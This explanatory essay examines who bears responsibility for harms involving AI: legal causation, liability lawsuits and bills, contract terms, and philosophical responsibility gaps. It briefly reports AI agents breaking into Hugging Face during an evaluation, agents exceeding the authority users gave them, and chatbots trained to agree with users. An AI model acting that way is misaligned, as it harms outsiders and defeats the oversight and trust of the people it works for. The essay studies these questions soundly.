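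Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay well off, for instance through government payments, but most economic activity no longer has much to do with them. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

The weakest step is from "the state no longer needs its citizens' work" to "the state no longer serves them". Norway earns a great deal from oil and still looks after its citizens, but it isn't a strong counterexample because it was a democracy before it found oil and still depends on its people for almost everything else.

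*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticises accounts of this kind for assuming, openly or not, that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This is a serious problem for the argument, because the losses could interrupt the progress. AI companies need investors, electricity and customers who can pay. If many people lost their incomes, the companies would lose some of those customers, and angry voters could elect governments that restrict data centres or tax automation. A slow process also gives people more time to react than a sudden takeover would.

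Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, so that governments do less to stop them and fewer people want governments to do so. The outcome then depends on timing, because voters and workers have the most power to interrupt the process while companies and governments still need them, but the harm may not yet be obvious enough to make them act. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals for slowing the process, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

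## Does a person's free choice break the link back to the system's maker?

When an AI system influences what someone does, its developer can argue that the person made the final choice. If applicants who were refused loans sued the firm that trained the lending model, the firm's lawyers would point out that the loan officer saw the recommendation and signed the refusal herself.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré defended the principle behind this reply in a 1959 book. They argued that a free, deliberate and informed later act normally relieves earlier contributors of causal responsibility for the outcome. PastPaperHero, a study site for law students, summarises a standard English example, R v Kennedy (2007). A man prepared a heroin injection for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the supplier had not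 caused the death, because the other man had made his own informed choice.

### How a later act breaks the chain

Courts in English-speaking countries usually ask two questions about causation, according to *Causation in the Law*, an overview on the website of the legal philosopher John Gardner. The first is whether the defendant's act contributed to the harm at all, which courts normally decide with the but-for test. The second is whether it contributed in the right way, which lawyers call "proximate cause".

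Suppose an attacker stabs a man, and the man drowns when a bridge collapses and the ambulance taking him to hospital falls into a river. He wouldn't have drowned if he hadn't been stabbed. The attacker is responsible for the wound, but a court is unlikely to hold him responsible for the drowning. Lawyers say that the collapse broke the chain of causation.

The stabbing did put the man on the bridge, so the causal link is not literally broken. Hart and Honoré argue that when we ask what caused something, we want to know what was abnormal about the situation, so we trace an outcome back only until we reach a new and independent abnormality.

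It is hard to see why a later cause should remove an earlier one, though. If A pays B to kill someone, B chooses freely, but A plainly had something to do with the death, and criminal law has separate rules on accomplices for people like A. A's payment doesn't make B's contribution any smaller. The idea that one cause pushes out another looks a lot like the pie fallacy, which treats blame as a fixed amount to be divided.

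*Causation in the Law* suggests, as a partial alternative, that courts sometimes draw these limits by asking which risks a person should bear. Someone bears more of the risk when he gives others a reason to act than when he only gives them an opportunity. A stabbing gives doctors a reason to operate, so even very bad treatment is less likely than a collapsing bridge to break the causal chain.

AI systems differ in whether they give users a reason to act or only an opportunity. A model that recommends a refusal gives the officer a reason to refuse. A chatbot that polishes an email for a fraudster gives him only an opportunity, since he already had his reason. If the distinction is sound, a user's choice should protect the developer of an advisory system from responsibility less than it protects the developer of a general-purpose tool.

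### Was the officer's act free, deliberate and informed?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a different article with the same title, lists the conditions a later actor must meet to break the causal chain in Anglo-American law. These conditions are quite technical, and the loan officer meets some much more easily than others.

A loan officer counts as legally free if she is a responsible adult who wasn't very drunk at the time, and no threat, emergency or legal duty compelled her decision. An officer with ninety seconds per file passes this test. Her quota leaves her little real control, which may excuse her morally, but it isn't coercion in the legal sense. If a regulation obliged lenders to follow the score, she would not count as free, because she would be acting under a legal duty.

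"Deliberate" is a much harder condition for the officer to meet. The later actor has to be highly culpable with respect to the harm itself, usually by intending it and sometimes by being reckless about it. Carelessness isn't enough. The officer intends to refuse, but not to turn away somebody who would have repaid. If she signs without reading, she is probably just careless. She might be reckless if she knew the scores from the district were bad and signed anyway.

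She isn't well informed either, because she doesn't know how thin the records are. If the developer knew and hid this from her, there is even more reason to hold it responsible. In criminal law, someone who deceives another person into doing harm may count as having done it directly, with the deceived person treated as an "innocent agent".

So Hart and Honoré's principle gives the developer little protection in the most common cases, where a user trusts a bad recommendation too much. It protects the developer more when a user knowingly does wrong. For example, an officer might have learned that the scores from the district are unreliable but welcome them as a pretext for turning away people she dislikes. Her act is free, deliberate and informed, so under the principle the developer would not normally be responsible for those refusals.

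### Exceptions

Even a free, deliberate and informed act doesn't always break the link to someone who acted earlier. In Stansbie v Troman, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the door unlocked, and a thief walked in and stole the owner's jewellery. The thief knew what he was doing, but leaving the door unlocked was careless because a thief might get in, so the decorator had to pay for the loss.

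The House of Lords took a similar view in a 1970 case about young offenders who damaged yachts while in the care of a government department. According to Gardner's overview, a court is unlikely to treat such behaviour as breaking the chain of causation, because it is rather predictable.

Developers would be liable for too much if they were liable for every misuse they could foresee. A shop that sells kitchen knives can foresee that a few customers will hurt people, but it isn't careless to sell knives to adults. Likewise, a developer can foresee that some users of a popular chatbot will try to commit fraud, but that alone doesn't make it careless to release the chatbot. But if the developer left out a safeguard against fraud that a reasonable developer would have included, fraud is the risk that made the omission careless, so the fraudster's free choice doesn't remove the developer's liability.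 Most of the argument is then about which safeguards are reasonable.

A person's choice also doesn't break the link if the defendant induced it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's list, the later actor must act independently of any motive the defendant supplied. The loan officer refuses because the score is low, and the developer sells the score so that lenders will act on it. The exception is easy to apply when a vendor selects misleading examples to make officers refuse more people. It is harder to apply when a chatbot has learned in training to agree with whatever its user believes, because the developer chose the training but not the message that persuaded the user.

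Sometimes an earlier wrong leaves a person with such bad options that a court won't treat their choice as free. PastPaperHero describes R v Wallace (2018), in which a man chose euthanasia after an attack left him with catastrophic injuries. The legal question was whether his injuries were still a significant cause of his death, and his choice did not automatically clear the attacker.

### Cases in which a person acted last

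The hardest lawsuits for this principle concern teenagers who died by suicide after long use of chatbots. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant had custody of the person or caused the mental state that led to the death. A teenager in distress is also very different from the free and informed adult in Hart and Honoré's account. But the families must show that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is hard because suicide usually has several causes.

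In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims go forward, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a ruling on whether the chatbot caused the boy's death.

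In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the maker of ChatGPT over his death in a California court in August 2025. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had misused the service. The case had not reached trial by the end of that year. The misuse argument treats the boy's conduct as an intervening act that breaks the link between the company and his death. But a company can't easily rely on that defence if the outcome is the very risk from which a reasonable developer would have protected vulnerable users, and it failed to do so.

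Benavides v. Tesla reached a verdict. In 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, and that he had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive.

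In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. The verdict fits the legal conditions quite well. The driver was careless but didn't intend to hit anyone, and a safer design would guard against a driver who stops paying attention. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The trial judge let the verdict stand in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

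Developers also argue that a user could have checked the output. In June 2026 a regional court in Germany ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google argued that users could verify the answers themselves. The court answered that the summaries would be pointless if users had to check them, Semafor reports.

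German courts normally don't impose a broad duty on search engines to monitor their results, because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews because people can already navigate the internet using ordinary links, according to PPC Land. They also thought users see no sign that they need to check a summary that reads like a complete answer, as Oxford Law Blogs explains. The court granted a temporary injunction ordering Google to stop spreading the claims, and Google has announced an appeal, according to ASIS International.

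The ruling on checking agrees with Hart and Honoré's condition. Someone who believes a false summary and avoids the publisher acts freely but isn't informed, even though she could have found out that the summary was false.

It is less clear that the reasoning would protect a loan officer's employer, because checking is her job and the bank pays her to do it. The developer could say it sold the model on the understanding that a professional would review each score. That is a fair argument about errors she could have found in the file, such as a wrong income figure, but not about the district's low scores, a pattern she couldn't have detected from any single file. American courts also haven't excused vendors just because their customer made the decision. In Mobley v. Workday, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software can be liable for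 discrimination as the employer's agent, according to Dickinson Wright.

### When the system acts last

The AI system can also act after the person, as when a user gives an agent an instruction and it does something she never asked for. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

An AI agent's act can't count as a free choice that breaks the causal chain, because the law doesn't treat a machine as a responsible actor. Dickinson Wright points to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Gardner's overview gives the example of a spring-gun, a gun that fires when somebody triggers a trap. A person who kills someone with a spring-gun has killed him directly, even if the mechanism leaves something to chance. By the same reasoning, a person who causes harm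 with an AI agent would have caused it directly, even if the agent is unpredictable.

A bridge collapse can break the causal chain even though no one chose it, as long as it is extraordinary. A user could argue that an AI agent's action did the same. If she asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet and it breaks into a supplier's server, she could hardly have expected that. But a developer that has seen its agents do such things in tests can't call the break-in extraordinary. The break-in could therefore break the link to the user but not the link to the developer.

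Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no defendant who had won with this argument, but it did find that Air Canada had tried. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. A Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

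Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that AB 316 would keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. The enacted text bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it expressly lets them present evidence on all three. Plaintiffs still have to prove every part of their case. The user with the spreadsheet could still argue that nobody in her position would have foreseen the break-in, and the developer of the lending model could still blame the officer.

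The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, would go further on hacking. It builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which generally requires a person to have intended the break-in. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover two groups:

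- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage.
- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

This rule for developers is close to the exception for the very risk. It also gives each party its own duty, so a developer couldn't escape liability by showing that the operator was reckless too. The rule for operators is less clear in MeriTalk's wording, which refers to the agent behaving recklessly. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* also quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley instead described the user deploying the agent recklessly. The difference matters because someone can carefully deploy an agent that then behaves recklessly.

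The bill was still pending on 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then control both houses, and many of their voters cared about AI.

Two lawsuits already seek to hold OpenAI responsible for its agents' conduct without such a law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked for a temporary injunction. Neither case had produced a final ruling by early November. The computer fraud claim faces a difficulty that Dickinson Wright describes. Such laws usually require intentional or knowing conduct,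 and a company may not know what its agents are doing.

### Moving the cost by contract

While legislators try to make AI companies pay for their systems' mistakes, the companies are using contracts to shift the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest providers, which it doesn't name, has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. According to Reworked, every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims the accuracy of the output and typically caps damages at the fees from the previous 12 months.

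Suppose the bank pays $200,000 a year for the lending model and then owes the refused applicants $3 million. With a typical cap, it could recover at most $200,000 from the developer, even if the developer had carelessly failed to test by district. The bank would bear more than 90 percent of the cost of an error that the developer was well placed to find.

A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it, and the applicants never agreed to anything with the developer. If the law gives them a claim against the developer, the bank's contract with the developer doesn't remove that claim.

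Individual users accept similar terms. PromptArmor, a security company, quotes terms of use from JPMorgan Chase that make customers responsible for everything their AI agents do, even if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". A customer who accepts these terms agrees in advance not to argue that her agent, like a collapsing bridge, failed through no fault of hers, so she may have to pay even when that is true.

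Some legislators would make users bear more of the liability. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would protect developers from many lawsuits if they disclosed how their systems work and did not act recklessly, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would remain liable for errors in work they did with AI.

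The idea makes sense under Hart and Honoré's principle, since disclosure is supposed to make the professional's decision an informed one. But the officer couldn't learn from a general description of the lending model that the score in front of her is wrong. To inform her decision, the disclosure would have to include something she could use, such as the model's error rate for applicants from that district.

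### Payment without a finding of fault

A victim can often get compensation without anyone working out who deserves blame. A settlement like the one in Garcia usually ends a case without a finding of fault. A German court can order a company to stop publishing a false claim without deciding that anyone there was careless. According to Gardner's overview, the default rule in the common law makes everyone who made a substantial causal contribution liable for the whole amount. Under that rule, if the bank had gone bankrupt and the developer still had money, the applicants could collect the full $3 million from the developer, even if the bank had behaved much worse.

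Fault is hardest to establish when no human meant any harm. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that lawyers and policy experts at a panel in Washington in October 2026 said existing law gives no straightforward answer in such cases. The speakers also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful.

The jury in Benavides assigned 67 percent of the fault to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. Florida has largely abandoned the rule that each party at fault owes the whole amount, so Tesla had to pay only its share of the compensation. But the $200 million in punitive damages wasn't reduced, because it punished Tesla's own conduct, which the driver's mistake didn't make any better. Juries don't explain their percentages, so nobody can tell whether the jurors thought the driver had behaved worse than Tesla or had simply played a more direct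 part in the crash.

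## Can the system be responsible, or is no one?

A court can order the bank to compensate the refused applicants without deciding who was to blame. Many of them will still feel that somebody did wrong, and sometimes it is hard to find anyone who did. A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems due but no one meets the conditions for it. The usual argument that AI systems create such gaps makes three claims:

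1. Nobody controlled what the system did, and nobody could have foreseen it.
2. The system can't be responsible itself.
3. Somebody ought to be to blame all the same.

Philosophers have disputed all three claims. If the claim about control is wrong, a person may be to blame. If the claim about the system is wrong, the system may be to blame. If nobody has to be to blame, the harm may have been an accident.

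### Learning machines and killer robots

The debate began with Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, in which he considers machines that keep learning after their makers sell them. He starts from an ordinary rule. If you follow a machine's manual, you are responsible for what happens, because the manual lets you predict what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, if you burn down your house with a candle, you are to blame, but if the candle explodes, the candle maker is.

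One of Matthias's examples is a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, since the lifts had changed their own settings while in use. It wasn't a flaw in the product either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

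Matthias accepts that a manufacturer may be to blame for not warning buyers, but he treats this as a separate matter. He rejects the reply that manufacturers can foresee failures statistically. He says that knowing 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't rule out errors in any particular lift, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible.

Our lending model is a poor example of Matthias's problem because it doesn't learn after the sale, and the developer could have found the fault by counting its errors in each district. Suppose the bank buys a newer version that updates itself every night from the latest repayments. A fault at a mobile network makes some customers who applied by phone pay late, and the model starts refusing phone applicants. The developer tested the model thoroughly, and the bank finds the problem after three weeks, in its monthly review of refusals. In this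 "phone case", it is much harder to say who, if anyone, did something wrong.

Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war in *Killer Robots*. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft bombs them for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error. A human who did this would face war crime charges, but it isn't clear whom we should try when the aircraft does it.

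*Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon's survey of the debate, summarises why Sparrow excuses each candidate for responsibility. The programmers couldn't predict what the machine would do once it had learned from experience. The commander's orders no longer determine which targets it picks. The machine isn't responsible because we can't punish it, according to a passage quoted in Danaher's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (2017). Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias instead thought that society couldn't do without learning machines and would have to adapt its morality and laws.

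Sparrow's argument depends on a machine that is independent enough to excuse the people around it but not enough to be responsible itself. Someone who pays for a killing is to blame even if the killer had his own reasons for agreeing, so Sparrow can't be right in general that nobody else is responsible for what an agent does when it acts on its own ends. And if the one who acts can't be responsible, the person behind him often seems more to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a handbook on AI, gives the example of an officer who arms a child soldier. If the child kills civilians, we blame the officer, although he had no control over the child at that moment.

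### Control over a risk

The officer knew when he handed over the gun that something like this could happen. Johannes Himmelreich uses the same idea to reply to Sparrow, according to Oimann and Tollon. A commander may have no control over a particular death that an autonomous weapon causes, but he controls the risk of such deaths because he decides whether to use the weapon.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* supports this with the case of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She couldn't steer and didn't know the seizure was coming, but she drove knowing that one could happen. On this view, she is a fair candidate for punishment, and so are the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car.

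The example is convincing if we imagine her doctor had told her not to drive. But suppose she had been free of seizures for ten years, her doctor had cleared her to drive, and she had the same accident. Few people would blame her, even though she knew there was still a small risk. Every driver, with or without epilepsy, knowingly takes some risk of hurting a cyclist. So knowing about a risk isn't enough for blame, and it also has to be a risk she shouldn't have taken.

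This distinction separates the two versions of the bank case. A developer that never checked a model's errors by district took a risk it shouldn't have. Matthias's point about statistics is no defence, because the developer could know that the model would probably wrong some applicants without being able to predict which ones. In the phone case, the developer and the bank also knew that a model that keeps learning might learn something silly. But they took sensible precautions and caught the error quickly, so it is hard to see what to blame them for.

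The phone case may still not be a responsibility gap, since it isn't obvious that blame is due. Customers accept some honest mistakes by banks. A real gap would need a harm that clearly calls for blame even though nobody took an unreasonable risk. The 2025 chapter allows that this can happen when the consequences are unforeseeable. The best candidates are probably harms of a new kind. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that no one at OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents would break into Hugging Face during an evaluation. Even then, developers can't use that excuse again, because they now know that agents may attack outsiders. Such a gap closes once people have seen the harm, although a system capable enough to keep finding new ways to cause harm could keep opening others.

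### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that discussions of "the" responsibility gap mix up four problems, only one of which concerns blame. The examples in the table apply their definitions to a bank.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame for a wrong | Nobody could have predicted or prevented the refusals |
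| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | The officer can't tell an applicant why his score is low |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A state-owned bank relies on a private firm's model, which outsiders can't examine |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Engineers look only at the model's average accuracy |

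Matthias describes a culpability gap, and learning machines aren't its only cause. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of an automated car whose behaviour may depend on the driver, the carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers, and several government agencies. Each party may have a good excuse for a crash. Philosophers call this "the problem of many hands", and large organisations caused it long before AI. AI adds to it by making the behaviour of the whole arrangement harder to predict and explain.

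The four gaps don't always occur together. If we discover that an engineer rigged the lending model against the district, we know whom to blame, but the officer still can't explain any particular score, so the accountability gap remains. A gap in active responsibility may also give us someone to blame, because engineers who never ask whom their model might hurt are often at fault for not asking.

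Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if the people who design, regulate and operate a system can regularly escape blame, they will have less reason to prevent harm, and victims may find it harder to get compensation. They suggest meaningful human control, the standard Santoni de Sio helped develop, as a way to address all four gaps.

### Partners and instruments

Another way to find a responsible person is to ask how people relate to the system. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) quotes a 2018 passage in which the philosopher Sven Nyholm says we should regard AI systems as taking part in human–robot collaborations, in which people "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machine does, rather than as acting on their own. If so, we can judge the people involved as we judge those who lead a team, such as a head chef who answers for a bad meal even if an assistant cooked it.

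Some critics accept that people supervise these systems but deny that the two act together. They say that people use AI systems as instruments, though unusual ones because they can act. This seems closer to the truth for today's systems. People who act together normally share an aim, and each can complain if another doesn't do their part. A lending model has no aim to share, and a loan officer would achieve nothing by complaining to it. A better comparison is a shepherd and his dog. The dog chooses which way to run, but the shepherd has to answer for it if the dog drives a neighbour's sheep onto the road.

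Whether the model is a partner or an instrument matters to the loan officer. If they are partners, she is the obvious supervisor, and its mistakes are partly hers. If it is an instrument, responsibility depends on who is using it for their own ends, which is mainly the bank. She didn't choose the model and can't switch it off, so her relation to it is hardly like a shepherd's to a sheepdog.

Both views become harder to defend as people supervise less. List imagines a military drone that guards a coastline on its own for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. People hardly supervise such a drone, but the military still uses it for its own purposes, so the instrument view is the easier of the two to defend.

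### The argument from design

The argument for a gap also relies on the claim that the system itself can't be responsible. Philosophers usually defend this claim by naming a capacity that machines lack. For Sparrow, it is the ability to suffer, without which punishment is pointless. The 2025 chapter likewise says that a responsible agent must be able to be affected by other people's reactions. It leaves open whether a machine ever could be, because if scientists replaced your neurons one by one with chips that did the same job, it would be hard to say when you stopped feeling pain.

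Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), point out the weakness of arguing that robots can't be responsible because they lack some capacity. Roboticists can promise to build whatever capacity a philosopher names into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore suppose that engineers have built a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible, because of how it acquired these capacities.

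They rely on one of Alfred Mele's manipulation cases, in which a dean has brainwashers give one philosopher the values of a more industrious colleague. The two then think alike, but Mele holds that the brainwashed one isn't autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot is in a similar position to her:

1. A robot needs some basic objective, such as a reward function, or it would have no motive to do anything, including learn.
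2. Its designers install this objective before the robot can assess it.
3. The robot can't get rid of the objective.
4. So the objective isn't authentically its own, and this undermines its responsibility for actions that stem from it.

One objection is that genes and upbringing shape people in the same way as design shapes robots. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that responsibility depends on the kind of influence. In their example, a tyrannical soldier raises his son to be a soldier too. The son becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with killing, and ends up as a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could give up its basic values like that.

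But people have values they can't give up either. Most of us can't stop minding pain or caring about our children, and we had these concerns before we could assess them. The mercenary probably kept them when he became an activist. If having an objective one can't give up rules out responsibility, people may not be responsible either.

Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of an objective needn't be an agent, which implies that evolution undermines our responsibility as much as an engineer undermines a system's. They could instead say that we differ from the system because nobody designed our fear of pain. But they would then have to explain why having a designer matters in itself, and philosophers who blame the manipulator in manipulation cases have had great trouble explaining that.

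A reward function is also less like a value than the argument assumes. Many systems, including most chatbots, receive no reward once people are using them, and the goals they picked up in training may differ from what the reward measured. The argument could be about those goals instead, since the system didn't choose them either. But then we would have to find out whether the system could revise them, rather than assume it couldn't.

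The theories that philosophers have developed for manipulated humans suggest that a designed agent could be responsible, though they make different demands on its designers:

- **Frankfurt** would hold a machine responsible if it identified with the desires that move it, whoever built it.
- **Fischer and Ravizza** would require its designers to give it time to take responsibility for its way of deciding, since they couldn't install this at the factory.
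- **Mele** would want it to be able to assess the values it started with and drop them.
- **Waller** would give a partial excuse to a robot built to kill a particular man, but not to a robot built to be a good neighbour that killed someone.

Pereboom and Galen Strawson would deny that the machine is responsible, but they also deny that people are. So being designed isn't the obstacle that Hakli and Mäkelä take it to be. It may still be very hard to design an agent that meets the stricter demands. The lending model meets none of them because it has no desires or values.

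### Free will in machines

List argues that an AI system could have free will, and that this is less far-fetched than it sounds. He sets three conditions: the system must act on something like beliefs and goals, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and goals must control what it does, so that it would have acted differently without them.

List judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether we explain its behaviour best by assuming that it does. We explain votes by saying that people compared the parties and picked one, and tracing their neurons would not help. A chess computer fails the test because we can describe it just as well as a rule that turns each position into a move. The lending model fails for the same reason. An agent that works for hours on a task and changes its plans when they fail is a better candidate, since its behaviour is very hard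 to explain without mentioning its goals.

Computers seem unable to act differently than they do, because the state of their circuits normally determines what happens next. List replies that this is true only at the level of the circuits. The same beliefs and goals are compatible with many circuit states, which may lead to different actions, so more than one action is possible at the level of beliefs and goals.

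An incompatibilist will say that these alternatives exist only because the description leaves out the details, just as a rolling die "could" land on any number if we ignore how it was thrown. List replies that human free will is no different. Judges and economists don't ask whether a person could have acted otherwise given the exact state of her neurons, and he sees no reason to hold machines to a stricter test. That is fair, but it makes his notion of free will fairly modest.

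List says that free will isn't enough for moral responsibility, which also requires moral cognition. Some animals may have free will on his definition, but we don't blame a fox for killing hens, because it can't think about whether killing them is wrong. He allows that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for responsibility.

If an AI system were responsible for a harm, its developer wouldn't automatically be cleared, since blaming one party need not reduce the blame on another. It would also be hard to know what to do with the system. Its developer could retrain it, but that looks more like a repair than a punishment.

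### Can a person and a system form one responsible agent?

Even if neither the officer nor the model is responsible alone, they may be responsible together. Some philosophers think that people and machines can form "hybrid agents", in which the machine carries part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), arguing that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either.

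Companies are a more familiar example of an agent with parts. A company has procedures for forming views, setting aims and correcting its mistakes, and List thinks a suitably organised one can meet his conditions for free will. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) are more sceptical. They argue that a group can act only through its members, who control what they themselves do, so responsibility ultimately lies with the members.

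A company such as the bank is a plausible agent because it has its own aims and can decide to work differently next year. The officer and the model together have no aims apart from the bank's, and they can't make that kind of decision. If there is a hybrid agent here, it is the bank, and the model is one part of its procedures, along with its rulebook and its credit committee. The bank can be responsible for the refusals without the model sharing any of that responsibility, just as the rulebook shares none of it.

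(A company is a designed agent too, so the argument from design might seem to clear it as well. A possible reply is that people inside a company can change its purpose, whereas a machine has to rely on someone outside it.)

Some philosophers hope that a group can be responsible when no individual in it is to blame. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that this works for learning machines, because the people involved may lack the necessary knowledge and control even as a group. They are right about cases in which nobody could have known. In the original bank case, though, the bank may have had the evidence. One department had the refusals, another had the complaints from the district, and nobody was assigned to compare them. Each employee might have a decent excuse, but the bank can't use it, because it assigned the jobs.

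### Does somebody have to be to blame?

Sparrow thinks respect for the dead requires that somebody be responsible for each death in war. He says that we treat an enemy soldier like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for killing him, and that the soldier's family are entitled to know who was responsible and why he died. He accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that makes this typical.

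Much of what the family want is answerability. An army could appoint an officer who has to investigate every death its autonomous weapons cause, explain it to the relatives and ground the aircraft if necessary. The officer could do this without being guilty of anything. But such an officer would be a poor substitute for a trial after a massacre of prisoners, which is the case Sparrow chose. His argument is strongest for terrible harms and has little bearing on a three-week error at a bank.

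People may want somebody to punish even when nobody deserves it. Danaher called this a "retribution gap" in 2016. Oimann and Tollon describe Steven Kraaijeveld's reply that our urge to punish can't justify blaming anyone. The urge can do real damage if it leads people to blame whoever is nearest, which is how a loan officer ends up in a moral crumple zone, so saying that nobody is to blame, when that is true, protects her.

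*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a responsibility gap, if one exists, needn't be a tragedy. We hold people responsible partly to stop them from doing the same thing again and partly to affirm the worth of the victim. But a programmer may be able to fix a system without anyone being punished, and we can honour a victim in other ways, such as with a funeral.

The argument about prevention is incomplete. The programmer can fix the fault only if she looks for it, and people look harder when they have something to lose. Liability might give them that motive without blame. If the bank has to pay for every wrongful refusal, it has a good reason to check, whether or not anyone there feels guilty.

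Some philosophers go further and welcome certain responsibility gaps. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed left and two patients who need it. The doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even though either choice would have been defensible. If a system applied a rule agreed in advance, nobody at the bedside would have to decide. Sparing the doctor that guilt seems like a gain, since it is hard to see what good it would do. But the hospital's managers chose the rule, so they can't claim that nobody decided. A bank could also use such a system to refuse awkward customers without anyone feeling bad about it. So a gap is worth welcoming only when a person in the same position would have done nothing wrong.

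Oimann and Tollon think the whole dispute rests on an older one. Before Peter Strawson published "Freedom and Resentment" in 1962, philosophers mostly assumed that a person is responsible first, for instance because she had control, and that this makes it right to hold her responsible. Strawson argued the reverse, that our practice of holding one another responsible, through reactions such as resentment and gratitude, determines who is responsible.

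If responsibility depends on control, a machine that removes people's control can leave a responsibility gap. If it depends on our practice of holding one another responsible, a new kind of machine is a reason to adapt the practice, as we have done before. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who takes the second view and still believes in responsibility gaps. But a practice can be wrong. Toddlers wouldn't become blameworthy if most people began to blame them. Defenders of the second view reply that resentment also has to be fitting, but it is difficult to say what makes it fitting without mentioning control.

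### Too many responsible people

Other philosophers think the trouble with AI is that too many parties are responsible, not too few. The capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise outside Zeebrugge in 1987, which killed nearly 200 people, illustrates the problem. According to the 2025 chapter, the crew member who should have closed the doors had gone to sleep, nobody checked the doors, and the designers had provided no warning light for the captain. Several people were to blame, and the hard part was working out who was responsible for what, and how much.

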